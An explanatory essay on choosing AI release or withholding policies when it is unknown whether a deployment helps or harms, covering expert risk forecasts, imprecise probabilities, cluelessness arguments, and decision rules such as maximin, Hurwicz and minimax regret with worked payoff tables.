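# Choosing AI Deployment Policies When It Is Unknown Whether They Help or Harm

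## What it means not to know whether a deployment helps or harms

A deployment policy for an AI system determines who may use it, for what purposes and under which restrictions. Developers set these policies when they release a model, limit access to it or hold it back, and governments do so when they license, restrict or ban one. People can usually tell whether the expected good outweighs the expected harm, but sometimes the credible evidence is not enough to judge. Decision theory, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain consequences, has methods for such cases, which analysts have used on problems such as climate adaptation and vaccination.

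A table is the simplest way to set out a choice of this kind. The rows are the options. The columns are states, where a state is one complete way the world might be, as far as it matters to the choice. Each cell holds a payoff, the net worth of the outcome in some common unit. Suppose a developer has finished a system and must either release it in full or withhold it:

| Option | The system is beneficial | The system is harmful |
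|---|---|---|
| Full release | +60 | −40 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

A developer who knew which column was right would release in the first and withhold in the second, but the developer has to pick the row without knowing the column. This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether a policy's net effect, compared with the alternative, is positive or negative.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

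In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as an insurer measures the chance of a house fire. Economists often call uncertainty that people can't measure "ambiguity". In the standard example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet on drawing red is a risk with the first urn and ambiguous with the second. Manski (2011) applies the idea to public policy, where a planner faces ambiguity when they have only partial knowledge of how people respond to a treatment and cannot put even a subjective probability on the rest. One of the paper's examples is a vaccination policy whose effect on illness the planner knows only in part.

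With the ambiguous urn, everybody at least agrees on how the draw works and what the prize is worth. Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree even on these. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a page by the US policy research organisation RAND, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model that links causes to effects, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough. Two officials might share every forecast about a new model and still disagree about releasing it, because one thinks faster medical research is worth some extra fraud and the other does not.

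Deep uncertainty and sign uncertainty are different things, and small changes to the table show how they come apart.

Suppose first that full release is worth +60 in one state and +10 in the other. The developer does not know how large the benefit is but does know that it is positive. Release is the better option in both states, so the uncertainty matters for budgets and expectations but not for the choice.

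Suppose a system's effect is +60 if it is beneficial and −40 if it is harmful, and everyone accepts a 70% probability that it is beneficial. The sign is unknown, but the developer can still compute an average effect of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = +30. The average stays positive as long as the probability of benefit is above 40%. People may still dislike the gamble, even though they agree on the probabilities and possible outcomes.

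Finally, suppose that one group of credible advisers puts the probability of benefit at 70% and another puts it at 20%. The first group's average is +30 and the second's is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 40 = −20. The two groups recommend opposite actions, and the table gives no basis for deciding how much weight each deserves. Some theorists would reason with the whole range of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probabilities. Others would choose without using probabilities. Sign uncertainty without agreed probabilities is the hard problem, and the three families of methods described at the end of this section are useful for dealing with it.

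### Why an AI release can go either way

Uncertainty about whether a deployment helps or harms arises with AI systems whose capabilities are new and general. Many other deployments don't have this problem. For example, after years of use, people know whether a transcription tool helps or harms, with some doubt about how much.

A model that is good at finding security flaws in software could reduce break-ins or increase them. The people who maintain a widely used program can run the model on their code and repair flaws before anybody exploits them. A criminal can run it on the same code, or study each published repair, work out which flaw it closed and attack organisations that have yet to install the repair. If a hospital takes 60 days to install an update and an attacker needs 90 days to build the attack, the attacker is too late. If the model cuts the attacker's work to two days, the hospital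 is exposed for 58. Whether break-ins rise or fall then depends largely on how fast defenders patch and who gets the model first. Neither is a property of the model, so a laboratory test can measure its capability accurately without showing whether releasing it would help or harm.

There is some evidence on whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May–June 2026 survey of a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI capabilities progress slowly and $70 billion if they progress rapidly. Forecasters who expected high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and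 human habits stay vulnerable. This points towards harm on one kind of outcome. But the forecasts are for different rates of overall AI progress, which a developer deciding about one model does not control.

Releasing a system also produces evidence that the developer lacks. Whether the system helps or harms may depend on how users, criminals and defenders behave. In that case, the most informative test is to give them the system, but the test may be impossible to undo. Nobody can recall model weights once strangers have downloaded them. Hosted access is easier to withdraw. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two already-released Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cutting off access stops further use but does not reverse a theft that has already happened.

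In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that this calls for precaution, because by the time anyone properly understands a system's effects, it may be too late to intervene. Where harms spread through connected systems, delay multiplies the damage, while the burdens of acting early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying interim test, often only add up. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures do most good before anybody has complete information. The argument is strong where a release could set off a cascade and a restriction would do little harm. It is weaker where the restriction could itself set off harm that compounds. If withholding the flaw-finding model leaves thousands of connected systems unrepaired while attackers obtain a similar tool elsewhere, the restriction causes the harm that multiplies.

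Competitors' responses add similar uncertainty. Withholding a system may leave would-be customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, while releasing it may push that competitor to hurry. Both effects are plausible, and no test of the system itself can show which will occur. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021) describes similar problems for governments adopting AI in public decision-making: the term "AI" is vague, the outcomes of using it are uncertain, and policy has trouble keeping pace with the technology.

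### How far experts disagree

Experts do not largely agree on the odds of severe risks, so a developer cannot simply take their numbers and compute an average. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to make predictions about threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites the tournament's median estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%.

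Both figures are low, but the eightfold gap between them matters a great deal when the stakes are large. Suppose the −40 in the table were −3,000 and, purely for illustration, each median were the probability that this one release ends badly. The average would be about +48 with the superforecasters' figure and about −32 with the AI experts' figure, so the choice of figure would determine whether the average is positive or negative.

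The forecasters' track record gives a developer very little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared superforecasters with domain experts once 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The experts came closer on that question, but over all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-run risk.

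Estimates differ even more between groups selected for their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 such participants. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones put it at 0.12%. These figures represent two ends of informed opinion and are a poor guide to its middle.

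The 2026 panel made newer forecasts about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. Experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar median probabilities, 62% and 70%, for a smaller disaster that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. These medians hide the spread between individuals. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about causes as well as probabilities. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one could happen, and others did not.

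These figures all concern very bad outcomes. Surveys about AI's overall effect find disagreement over whether it will be positive or negative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in an earlier round of the panel, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When the Pew Research Center put a similar question to different samples, 56% of its AI experts expected a positive effect and 15% a negative one. Among the general public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one.

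Individual researchers are often uncertain too. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, 64% gave some probability both to extremely good and to extremely bad long-run outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. Respondents also disagreed on a question close to policy, which was what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 39% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed.

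That is a nearly even split on which direction to push among people who know the technology well, though they answered three years ago and progress has been rapid since. None of these surveys included the question a developer faces, which is how much difference releasing this system now would make.

### Compared with what?

The table assigns withholding a value of zero by convention, so that the value of release is measured relative to withholding. The zero does not mean that nothing happens when a developer withholds a system.

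The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth round of the panel, which dealt with benefits. The forecasts for rapid AI progress include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. No single release accounts for all of these benefits or all of the catastrophic risk, but a policy of withholding releases gives up some share of the benefits, and some people die who would have lived.

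Changing the alternative to release can change whether release helps or harms, even if the system stays the same. Suppose release is still worth +60 if the system is beneficial and −40 if it is harmful, measured against the world as it is today, but withholding it would lead a careless rival to launch something worth −50. Release now beats withholding by 110 if the system is beneficial and by 10 if it is harmful, so the sign is no longer uncertain, even though nobody has learned anything about the system. If the realistic alternative is instead a six-month delay for repairs, after which release would be worth +50 or −10, then releasing immediately gains 10 if the system is beneficial and loses 30 if it is harmful. The developer would need to be more than 75% confident of benefit to prefer immediate release to the delay, compared with 40% when the alternative is permanent withholding and no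 rival launches.

"Do nothing" is therefore a policy like any other, and its effects may be just as hard to predict. If the rival's behaviour is also uncertain, the states must include it, and the table grows from two columns to four, one for each combination of a beneficial or harmful deployment and a rival that launches or holds off.

### Three families of methods

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing from a table of options and possible states of the world without using probabilities. The user must list the options and states, enter a payoff for each combination, and accept the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best payoff available in the same state. Robust decision making uses a computer to test policies against a great many possible futures. The user must supply a model of how each policy would play out, ranges for the unknowns, and a standard for acceptable performance.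 Adaptive pathways are sequences of actions with the conditions for moving between them fixed in advance. The user must specify what to monitor and which readings will change the policy, and must still be able to make the change when those readings occur.

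## Whether expected value can still decide

Bayesian decision theory has a short answer to the developer's problem. A rational person, on this view, holds a definite probability for every state that matters, revises it as evidence arrives, and picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities. If p is the probability that the system is beneficial, the expected value of full release is

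60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40

which is positive above the familiar threshold of p = 0.4. A developer who puts p at 0.45 should release (+5), and one who puts it at 0.35 should withhold (−5).

Bayesians can also combine the estimates of the two groups of advisers who put p at 0.7 and 0.2. If the developer gives the optimistic group weight w, then p = 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.5w. Equal weights give p = 0.45, so the developer should release. But the verdict depends on w, and the developer may know no more about how far to trust each group than about the system itself. A Bayesian would reply that the developer must still have some opinion about w and should act on it. The dispute is over whether evidence can be so poor that a rational person has no definite probability to act on.

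### Imprecise probabilities

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives an example of such evidence, although it defends definite probabilities. A stranger in the street pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object is toothpaste all look arbitrary, and a cleverer onlooker with the same evidence would do no better. Several philosophers, including James Joyce and Isaac Levi, think that a rational opinion in such a case is imprecise. They represent it as the set of all probabilities that the evidence does not exclude.

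Suppose the developer's evidence can't rule out any probability from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected value of release then runs from −20 to +30, and which option is better depends on which of these probabilities is used. A developer who instead thought every value in the range equally likely would have a definite probability, the average of 0.45, and would release. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes indeterminate belief from spreading confidence over the candidate probabilities. Someone with an indeterminate belief suspends judgement, which is more than distrusting exact numbers or allowing for errors in a model.

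A set of probabilities gives no single expected value to maximise, so the developer needs another decision rule. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) uses the maximality rule, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible probability. An option is permissible if no alternative is preferred to it. If the range were 0.5 to 0.9, release would be worth between +10 and +50 and would be the only permissible choice. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7, release and withholding are both permissible.

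Other rules do pick an option, but they pick different ones. A developer who used the midpoint of the range, 0.45, would release, while one who compared the lowest expected values, −20 for release and 0 for withholding, would withhold. Elga objects that under the midpoint rule, someone whose probability for toothpaste runs from 10% to 80% must value a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the definite probability they were trying to avoid. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit the lowest-value rule's pessimism but surely does not require it.

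### The argument from cluelessness

Philosophers call a more radical version of this problem cluelessness. Any act has consequences far beyond what anyone can foresee. Mogensen illustrates this with the story of Johann Kühberger, a church musician who reportedly said that, when they were both boys, he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. In 2000 James Lenman used cluelessness to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. He argued that if unforeseeable consequences make up most of an act's value, people who try to choose by consequences have almost no basis for choosing.

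Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejected much of Lenman's argument but found a harder problem behind it, which Mogensen then combined with the maximality rule. Applied to release and withholding, the argument has three premises:

1. There is some evidence that the indirect and long-run effects of release would be much better than those of withholding, and some evidence that they would be much worse.
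2. The evidence singles out no probability for how these effects balance, and the admissible probabilities disagree about which option has the higher expected value.
3. Where the admissible probabilities disagree in this way, expected consequences give no reason to prefer either option.

If all three are true, a developer has no reason based on consequences to favor either releasing or withholding.

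Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. There is good evidence that the nets save children's lives. But saving children also affects population size, and Mogensen describes conflicting research on how much. Some studies find that parents respond to lower child mortality by having correspondingly fewer children, and others find a smaller response. A larger population could damage the natural world or produce more inventions. Greaves notes that governments face the same kind of choice when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes for healthcare. Releasing the flaw-finding model is also this kind of choice, since its effects through attackers and rival developers could be good or bad.

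DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends a version based on unawareness. People can picture most possible outcomes only coarsely, and nobody has thought of some others. DiGiovanni argues that we therefore cannot say how an ideal reasoner with our evidence would rank two actions by their total consequences, so we are not justified in preferring any action to any other on those grounds. The argument concerns impartial concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times. A regulator who answers for one country over the next ten years has a smaller problem, though there may still be important effects that nobody has thought of.

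### Ignorance that cancels and evidence that conflicts

A natural reply to the first premise is that unknown effects cancel out. Greaves thinks only some of them do.

Helping an old woman across a road slightly changes other people's journeys and meetings. This affects which children they conceive, and so the course of history. The actual effects will almost certainly not cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract 1, the total is on average about 80 away from zero, and the average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. But for every story in which helping leads to an additional dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. Releasing an AI system also has such effects. If some distant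 effect worth 1,000 is as likely to follow from withholding as from release, it contributes 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0, and the expected value of release is still 100p − 40.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which is to give possibilities equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The result depends on how the developer divides up the states, so it can change without any new evidence about the system. With the two states in the developer's table, p is 1/2 and release is worth +10. If the developer splits the harmful state into harm through cyberattacks and harm through fraud, there are three states with a probability of 1/3 each, and release is worth about −7. If the developer splits the beneficial state instead, p rises to 2/3 and release is worth about +27.

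The problem also arises with continuous quantities, even without splitting a state. Suppose release is beneficial if attackers need more than 40 days to build an attack, and the developer knows only that they need between 10 and 100 days. Spreading the probability evenly over the number of days gives p = 60/90, or about 0.67, which favours release. The developer could equally well measure the attackers' speed, which is between 1 and 10 attacks per 100 days. Spreading the probability evenly over speed gives p = 1.5/9, or about 0.17, which favours withholding.

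Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails for this reason but thinks a restricted form must be true. If all you know is that someone is about to flip a coin, any probability of heads other than 1/2 seems arbitrary. Medical statisticians also often start from a "flat" prior, which is a form of the same principle, and anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice based on a trial. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly holds that nobody can defend the principle independently but practical reasoning cannot do without it. It seems right to restrict the principle to cases with a real symmetry, such as the story of the old woman, where swapping the two acts turns each possible history into an equally plausible counterpart. The developer's table lacks this symmetry, because swapping "beneficial"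 and "harmful" does not turn each possibility into an equally plausible one.

Conflicting evidence has no such symmetry. The arguments that a flaw-finding model helps defenders concern how quickly organisations install repairs, while the arguments that it helps attackers concern old systems and human habits. Both sets are inconclusive, but they may not be equally strong, and even a small difference in strength can matter a great deal. Suppose an indirect effect worth 1,000 favours release with probability q and withholding otherwise, so that it contributes 2,000q − 1,000. If q is exactly 0.5, the contribution is zero. If every q from 0.49 to 0.51 is admissible, the contribution runs from −20 to +20. For a developer with a definite p of 0.45, the total could then be anywhere between −15 and +25.

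Making one option slightly better can distinguish a tie from a case where estimates disagree about which option is better. If release and withholding are exactly tied, an extra benefit of 1 from release settles the matter. If estimates of the expected value of release run from −20 to +30, the same benefit shifts the range to −19 to +31, and they still disagree. A developer can comfortably toss a coin to break a tie, but less comfortably when there may be strong reasons for one option.

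Even great ignorance does not by itself create a conflict. Mogensen cites Joyce's example of a coin drawn from an urn in which each coin is matched by another with the opposite bias. You know nothing about the drawn coin's bias, but your probability for each side should be exactly 1/2.

DiGiovanni argues that the effects we are unaware of are not symmetric either, because discovering one consequence plausibly gives us evidence about those still undiscovered, which it would not do if they were symmetric. In the comments, Robi Rahman replied that we should then update our estimates in the direction of the discovery. DiGiovanni answered that there is evidence for updating in several directions, and that not knowing how to update overall is different from having no reason to update. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is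 worse than Greaves thinks. But even if the distinction is blurred, the effects of an AI release through attackers and competitors are a clear case of conflicting evidence.

### Whether a rational person needs a definite probability

Elga disputes the second premise, arguing that perfectly rational people always have definite probabilities. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80%, and you know that someone will offer you two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it does not. Bet B wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it does not. As the probability of rain goes from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A falls from $12.50 to −$5 and that of Bet B rises from −$7.50 to $10, so the maximality rule permits you to refuse each of them. But if you refuse both, you give up the $5 you were guaranteed to win by taking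 both. A person with a definite probability never does this, because Bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60%, and Bet B does if it is above 40%.

The developer could face the same situation. Suppose a contract costs the developer 40 if the system turns out to be beneficial and pays 60 if it turns out to be harmful. Releasing the system and signing the contract would together yield +20 in both states, yet with p anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, the developer could permissibly decline each. Few such contracts exist, so the loss is mostly hypothetical. Elga, however, objects to the theory itself, because a rule that permits declining both can hardly describe perfect rationality.

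Elga argues against the obvious repair, which is to say that refusing both bets is irrational even though refusing either one alone is not. He considers Sally, who cares only about money. When Sally is offered Bet B, the consequences of accepting or refusing it are the same whether or not she has already refused Bet A. Elga asks why rationality should then require her to accept Bet B in one case and not in the other.

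*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues against Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Michael St Jules suggested one way to do so in the comments on *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026), a post that uses Elga's argument to dismiss the unawareness argument. Accepting Bet A rules out ending up with neither bet, so someone who looks ahead has a reason to accept it, even though it would be optional on its own. This reply works for Elga's example, in which the person knows about both bets in advance. It is less help to an organisation whose departments make such decisions separately.

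Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that imprecise probabilities face the same worry about arbitrariness that motivated them. If the evidence cannot justify p = 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a range that starts at exactly 0.2. The exact limit sometimes determines whether a developer must release. Under the maximality rule, a range of 0.41 to 0.7 requires release, and a range of 0.39 to 0.7 does not. Carr prefers definite probabilities combined with uncertainty about what one ought to believe, which takes the developer back to choosing w. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove that a rational person's probabilities must be spread widely enough for the cluelessness argument to work, and relies largely on intuition here.

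Even if Elga is right, the developer still has a problem, because Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several definite probabilities. One rational developer could hold p = 0.3 and withhold while another holds p = 0.6 and releases. Each would have an answer, but neither could show the other, or the public, that its answer was right.

### What remains when the probabilities disagree

The maximality rule permits the developer either to release or to withhold. Critics say that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis, but their real complaint is that the rule gives no guidance. Greaves considers two alternatives. The first is a stricter rule that permits an option only if it is best on every admissible probability, which here would make both release and withholding wrong. On the second, it is indeterminate which of them is permissible. Greaves tentatively thinks indeterminacy best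 explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but also points out that people choose jobs and degree courses on inconclusive evidence without being paralysed.

Another objection is that people have to choose something, so they may as well act on their best guess. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose does not create a reason to choose one option over the other. Both points seem right. The developer has to either release or withhold, and can choose by using a best guess of 0.45. But a developer who releases on that basis cannot tell advisers who put p at 0.2 that expected value required the release.

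A best guess would deserve more weight if people's hunches about overall consequences were somewhat better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that success in near-term forecasting is weak evidence that they are, but thinks it unclear how to weigh this against possible bias in which consequences people think of. The existential-risk tournament somewhat supports this caution, since participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views of long-run risk.

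In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred (2026), in *Results*, reports that the competition drew 76 essays and did not significantly change the minds of the three judges. Two of the judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen, so the judges' reaction is limited evidence that the argument is sound. Some of the winning essays show how to get more guidance from imprecise probabilities.

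Thornley (2026) argues in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* that some options can be ruled out by comparing them with lotteries over the others. Suppose the developer could also release a restricted version worth +10 if the system is beneficial and −10 if it is harmful, which has an expected value of 20p − 10. The maximality rule permits the restricted version because it beats full release when p is below 0.375 and beats withholding when p is above 0.5. But a lottery with a one-in-five chance of full release, and otherwise withholding, has an expected value of 20p − 8. This is 2 more than the restricted version for every p, so Thornley's argument rules out the restricted version. The method does not help the developer choose between full release and withholding, since each is the best option under some admissible probabilities.

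Magnus Vinding's essay proposes replacing the yes-or-no verdict with degrees of preference. One of its measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by half the ranges' combined width. For release against withholding, this is 5/25 = 0.2, a weak preference for release. A single probability that favors the other option no longer prevents a verdict, but the result still depends on the limits of the probability range. Lowering the bottom of that range from 0.2 to 0.1 brings the measure to zero. One judge doubted that anyone could draw these limits clearly enough to use the measure.

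A third winning essay defends a form of "bracketing", basing decisions on the consequences one is not clueless about. The developer would ask whether release is better or worse for each person affected, and count only the people for whom it can tell. If release would clearly help some patients and its effect on everyone else were unclear, this would favour release. One judge liked the reasoning but doubted it would give much guidance in practice, because an act may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

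DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who know nothing about total consequences, so cluelessness does not make every choice arbitrary. DiGiovanni also trusts intuitive comparisons where people understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. That would cover a familiar transcription tool but perhaps not a new flaw-finding model. If the credible range of p for the new model includes 0.4, the developer can look for an option that performs acceptably across the whole range, keep the choice open while more evidence comes in, or use a rule that needs no probabilities.

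## Minimax regret and the other rules for choosing without probabilities

Statisticians and economists devised most of the rules for choosing without probabilities around 1950. They treated such a choice as a game against nature, in which one player picks a row of the payoff table and nature picks the column without caring who wins. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s. Four rules have had most of the attention:

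- Maximin, from the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option whose worst payoff is best. It maximises minₛ u(a, s).
- Hurwicz's rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, weighs an option's best payoff against its worst. It maximises α · maxₛ u(a, s) + (1 − α) · minₛ u(a, s), where the user chooses α, a degree of optimism between 0 and 1.
- Equal weighting, often called Laplace's rule, applies the principle of indifference. It maximises the plain average of u(a, s) over all the states.
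- Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage (1951), starts from the regret r(a, s) = M(s) − u(a, s), where M(s) is the highest payoff that any available option has in state s. It minimises maxₛ r(a, s).

Full release has a regret of 0 if the system is beneficial and 40 if it is harmful. Withholding has a regret of 60 if the system is beneficial and 0 if it is harmful. The rules then disagree:

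| Rule | Full release | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −40 | 0 | Withhold |
| Hurwicz (weighted best and worst) | 100α − 40 | 0 | Release if α is above 0.4 |
| Equal weighting (average payoff) | +10 | 0 | Release |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 40 | 60 | Release |

Hurwicz's threshold of 0.4 equals the probability threshold for expected value, but α is the weight on whichever state gives an option its best outcome, not a probability of benefit. For an option that pays off only if the system is harmful, α would be the weight on the harmful state.

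### Why maximin keeps the status quo

Withholding is worth 0 in both states, and a policy whose sign is uncertain is worth less than 0 in at least one. Maximin therefore rules out every such policy. The developer would still withhold if the benefit of release were 60 million, or if the harm were a hundredth of a unit. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, gives an example of a bet that you should decline under maximin. You find a discarded bag in a park, and a friend offers you a million pounds unless the bag holds a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case you owe a penny.

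This preference for the status quo depends on counting withholding as 0 in every state. Suppose the system is beneficial if attackers already have similar tools and harmful if they do not. A developer who recorded how well things go overall might enter −100 for withholding in the beneficial state, because defenders would be losing badly, and −40 for release, which is 60 better. In the harmful state the entries are still 0 for withholding and −40 for release. The worst payoff is now −100 for withholding and −40 for release, so maximin selects release. The choice changes even though the developer has only subtracted 100 from both payoffs in the beneficial state, which leaves the difference between the options the same.

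Regret uses only the differences within a column, so it stays at 40 and 60 wherever the developer puts the zero. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, think this makes regret attractive for planners. In their field, energy investment, the cost of building a hydrogen network could dominate a scenario even though it has nothing to do with how many power stations to build. They also point out that a scenario that is a disaster under every option can determine the maximin choice. If a rival's system causes a catastrophe that leaves the developer at −3,000 after releasing and −3,001 after withholding, maximin selects release because of that one unit, whatever the payoffs in the other states. Minimax regret gives the disaster almost no influence, because the choice makes almost no difference there.

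Anderson and Zachary also compared the two approaches on tables with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The chosen option cost 0.329 on average under minimax regret and 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost. This advantage is small and may not hold for real tables, where costs are not random.

### Whether the two errors deserve equal treatment

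Minimax regret gives the same weight to a benefit the developer fails to deliver as to a harm of equal size that the developer causes. If release would gain b in the beneficial state and lose h in the harmful one, a developer following the rule releases when b is greater than h.

Minimax regret can still rule out a policy that risks catastrophe. If the −40 were −3,000, the largest regret would be 3,000 for release and 60 for withholding, so the developer would withhold. The rule treats the two kinds of error alike, but larger errors count for more. Whether that is good enough depends largely on what the payoffs include.

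The payoffs may leave out that some errors are easier to correct than others. A developer who has wrongly published model weights cannot take them back, but one who wrongly withholds a system may discover the mistake and release it a year later, having lost perhaps 20 of the 60. The largest regret from withholding is then 20, below the 40 for release, so withholding minimizes the maximum regret. In the all-or-nothing table, both errors are permanent, which overstates the regret from withholding whenever the developer would go on learning.

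Responsibility is harder to put into the payoffs. Many people would blame a developer more for a fraud wave its system caused than for late cures. If harm counts k times as much as forgone benefit, the regret of release is 40k, and the developer withholds if k is above 1.5. A hospital patient waiting for a cure might reasonably ask for k = 1. Weighting harm and forgone benefit equally is therefore a moral position, and a developer who uses minimax regret should be ready to defend it or state a different k.

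When losses have no credible upper limit, a developer can always describe a harmful state whose loss exceeds the benefit of release. If the table includes that state, minimax regret leads the developer to withhold release, just as maximin does. The choice between the two rules therefore hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether that state belongs in the table.

### Milnor's axioms and what each rule gives up

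Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the rules by asking which general conditions, or axioms, each satisfies. All four rules satisfy the basic ones. They rank the options in a given table completely and consistently (ordering), ignore the labels on options and states (symmetry), prefer an option that is better in every state (domination), and do not reverse a strict preference because of a vanishingly small change in payoffs (continuity). They part company over four others:

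- Row adjunction: adding an option does not change how the existing options compare.
- Column linearity: adding the same amount to every payoff in one column changes nothing.
- Column duplication: splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing.
- Convexity: if two options are equally good, a half-and-half mixture of them is at least as good as either.

| Rule | Row adjunction | Column linearity | Column duplication | Convexity |
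|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Hurwicz (α above 0) | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks |
| Equal weighting | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Minimax regret | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

The example above, which moves the zero point of one column, shows that maximin violates column linearity. Hurwicz's rule can violate it too, since with α = 0.3 the developer withholds before the change and releases after it. A three-state example shows that Hurwicz's rule also violates convexity. If one option yields 100 only in the first state and another yields 100 only in the second, both score 100α. An equal mixture of them yields 50, 50 and 0, so it scores only 50α. Equal weighting violates column duplication because splitting a state gives it more weight, as happened when the harmful state was split into cyberattacks and fraud.

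Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates Milnor's theorem that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, domination, row adjunction and column linearity. Equal weighting violates column duplication, so no rule satisfies all six axioms. A developer who wants an answer that depends neither on the zero point nor on how finely the states are divided therefore has to accept one that can depend on which options are being compared.

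Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a related impossibility without using column linearity. The proof needs a stronger form of domination, which says that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. It can be illustrated with three options whose payoffs in three states are 2, 1 and 1 for A, 1, 2 and 2 for B, and 2, 2 and 1 for C. If the last two states were a single state, A would be worth 2 and 1 and B would be worth 1 and 2, so by symmetry they would be equally good. By column duplication, they are still equally good after the split. B and C are also equally good, because swapping the first and third states turns one into the other. By row adjunction, both comparisons still hold when all three options are available, so A and C must be equally good. But domination makes C better than A, because C is never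 worse and is better in the second state.

Minimax regret violates the stronger form of domination as well as row adjunction. Suppose the developer could also release a clumsier version of the system, worth +55 or −40. Its regrets would be 5 and 40, so its largest regret would equal that of full release, even though full release is never worse and sometimes better. The developer can avoid such ties by discarding dominated options before applying the rule.

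Gustafsson would rather give up column duplication and look for a principled way to divide the states, distinguishing two states only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Schwarz replies that this leads to terrible advice for someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black. The next raven could be many colours other than black, so giving the states equal weight favours betting against black. Schwarz thinks that people can always assign probabilities in real cases, even if only vague ones, and that all rules for choosing without probabilities are terrible. But a developer whose probability is vague, ranging from 0.2 to 0.7, still needs a rule for acting on it.

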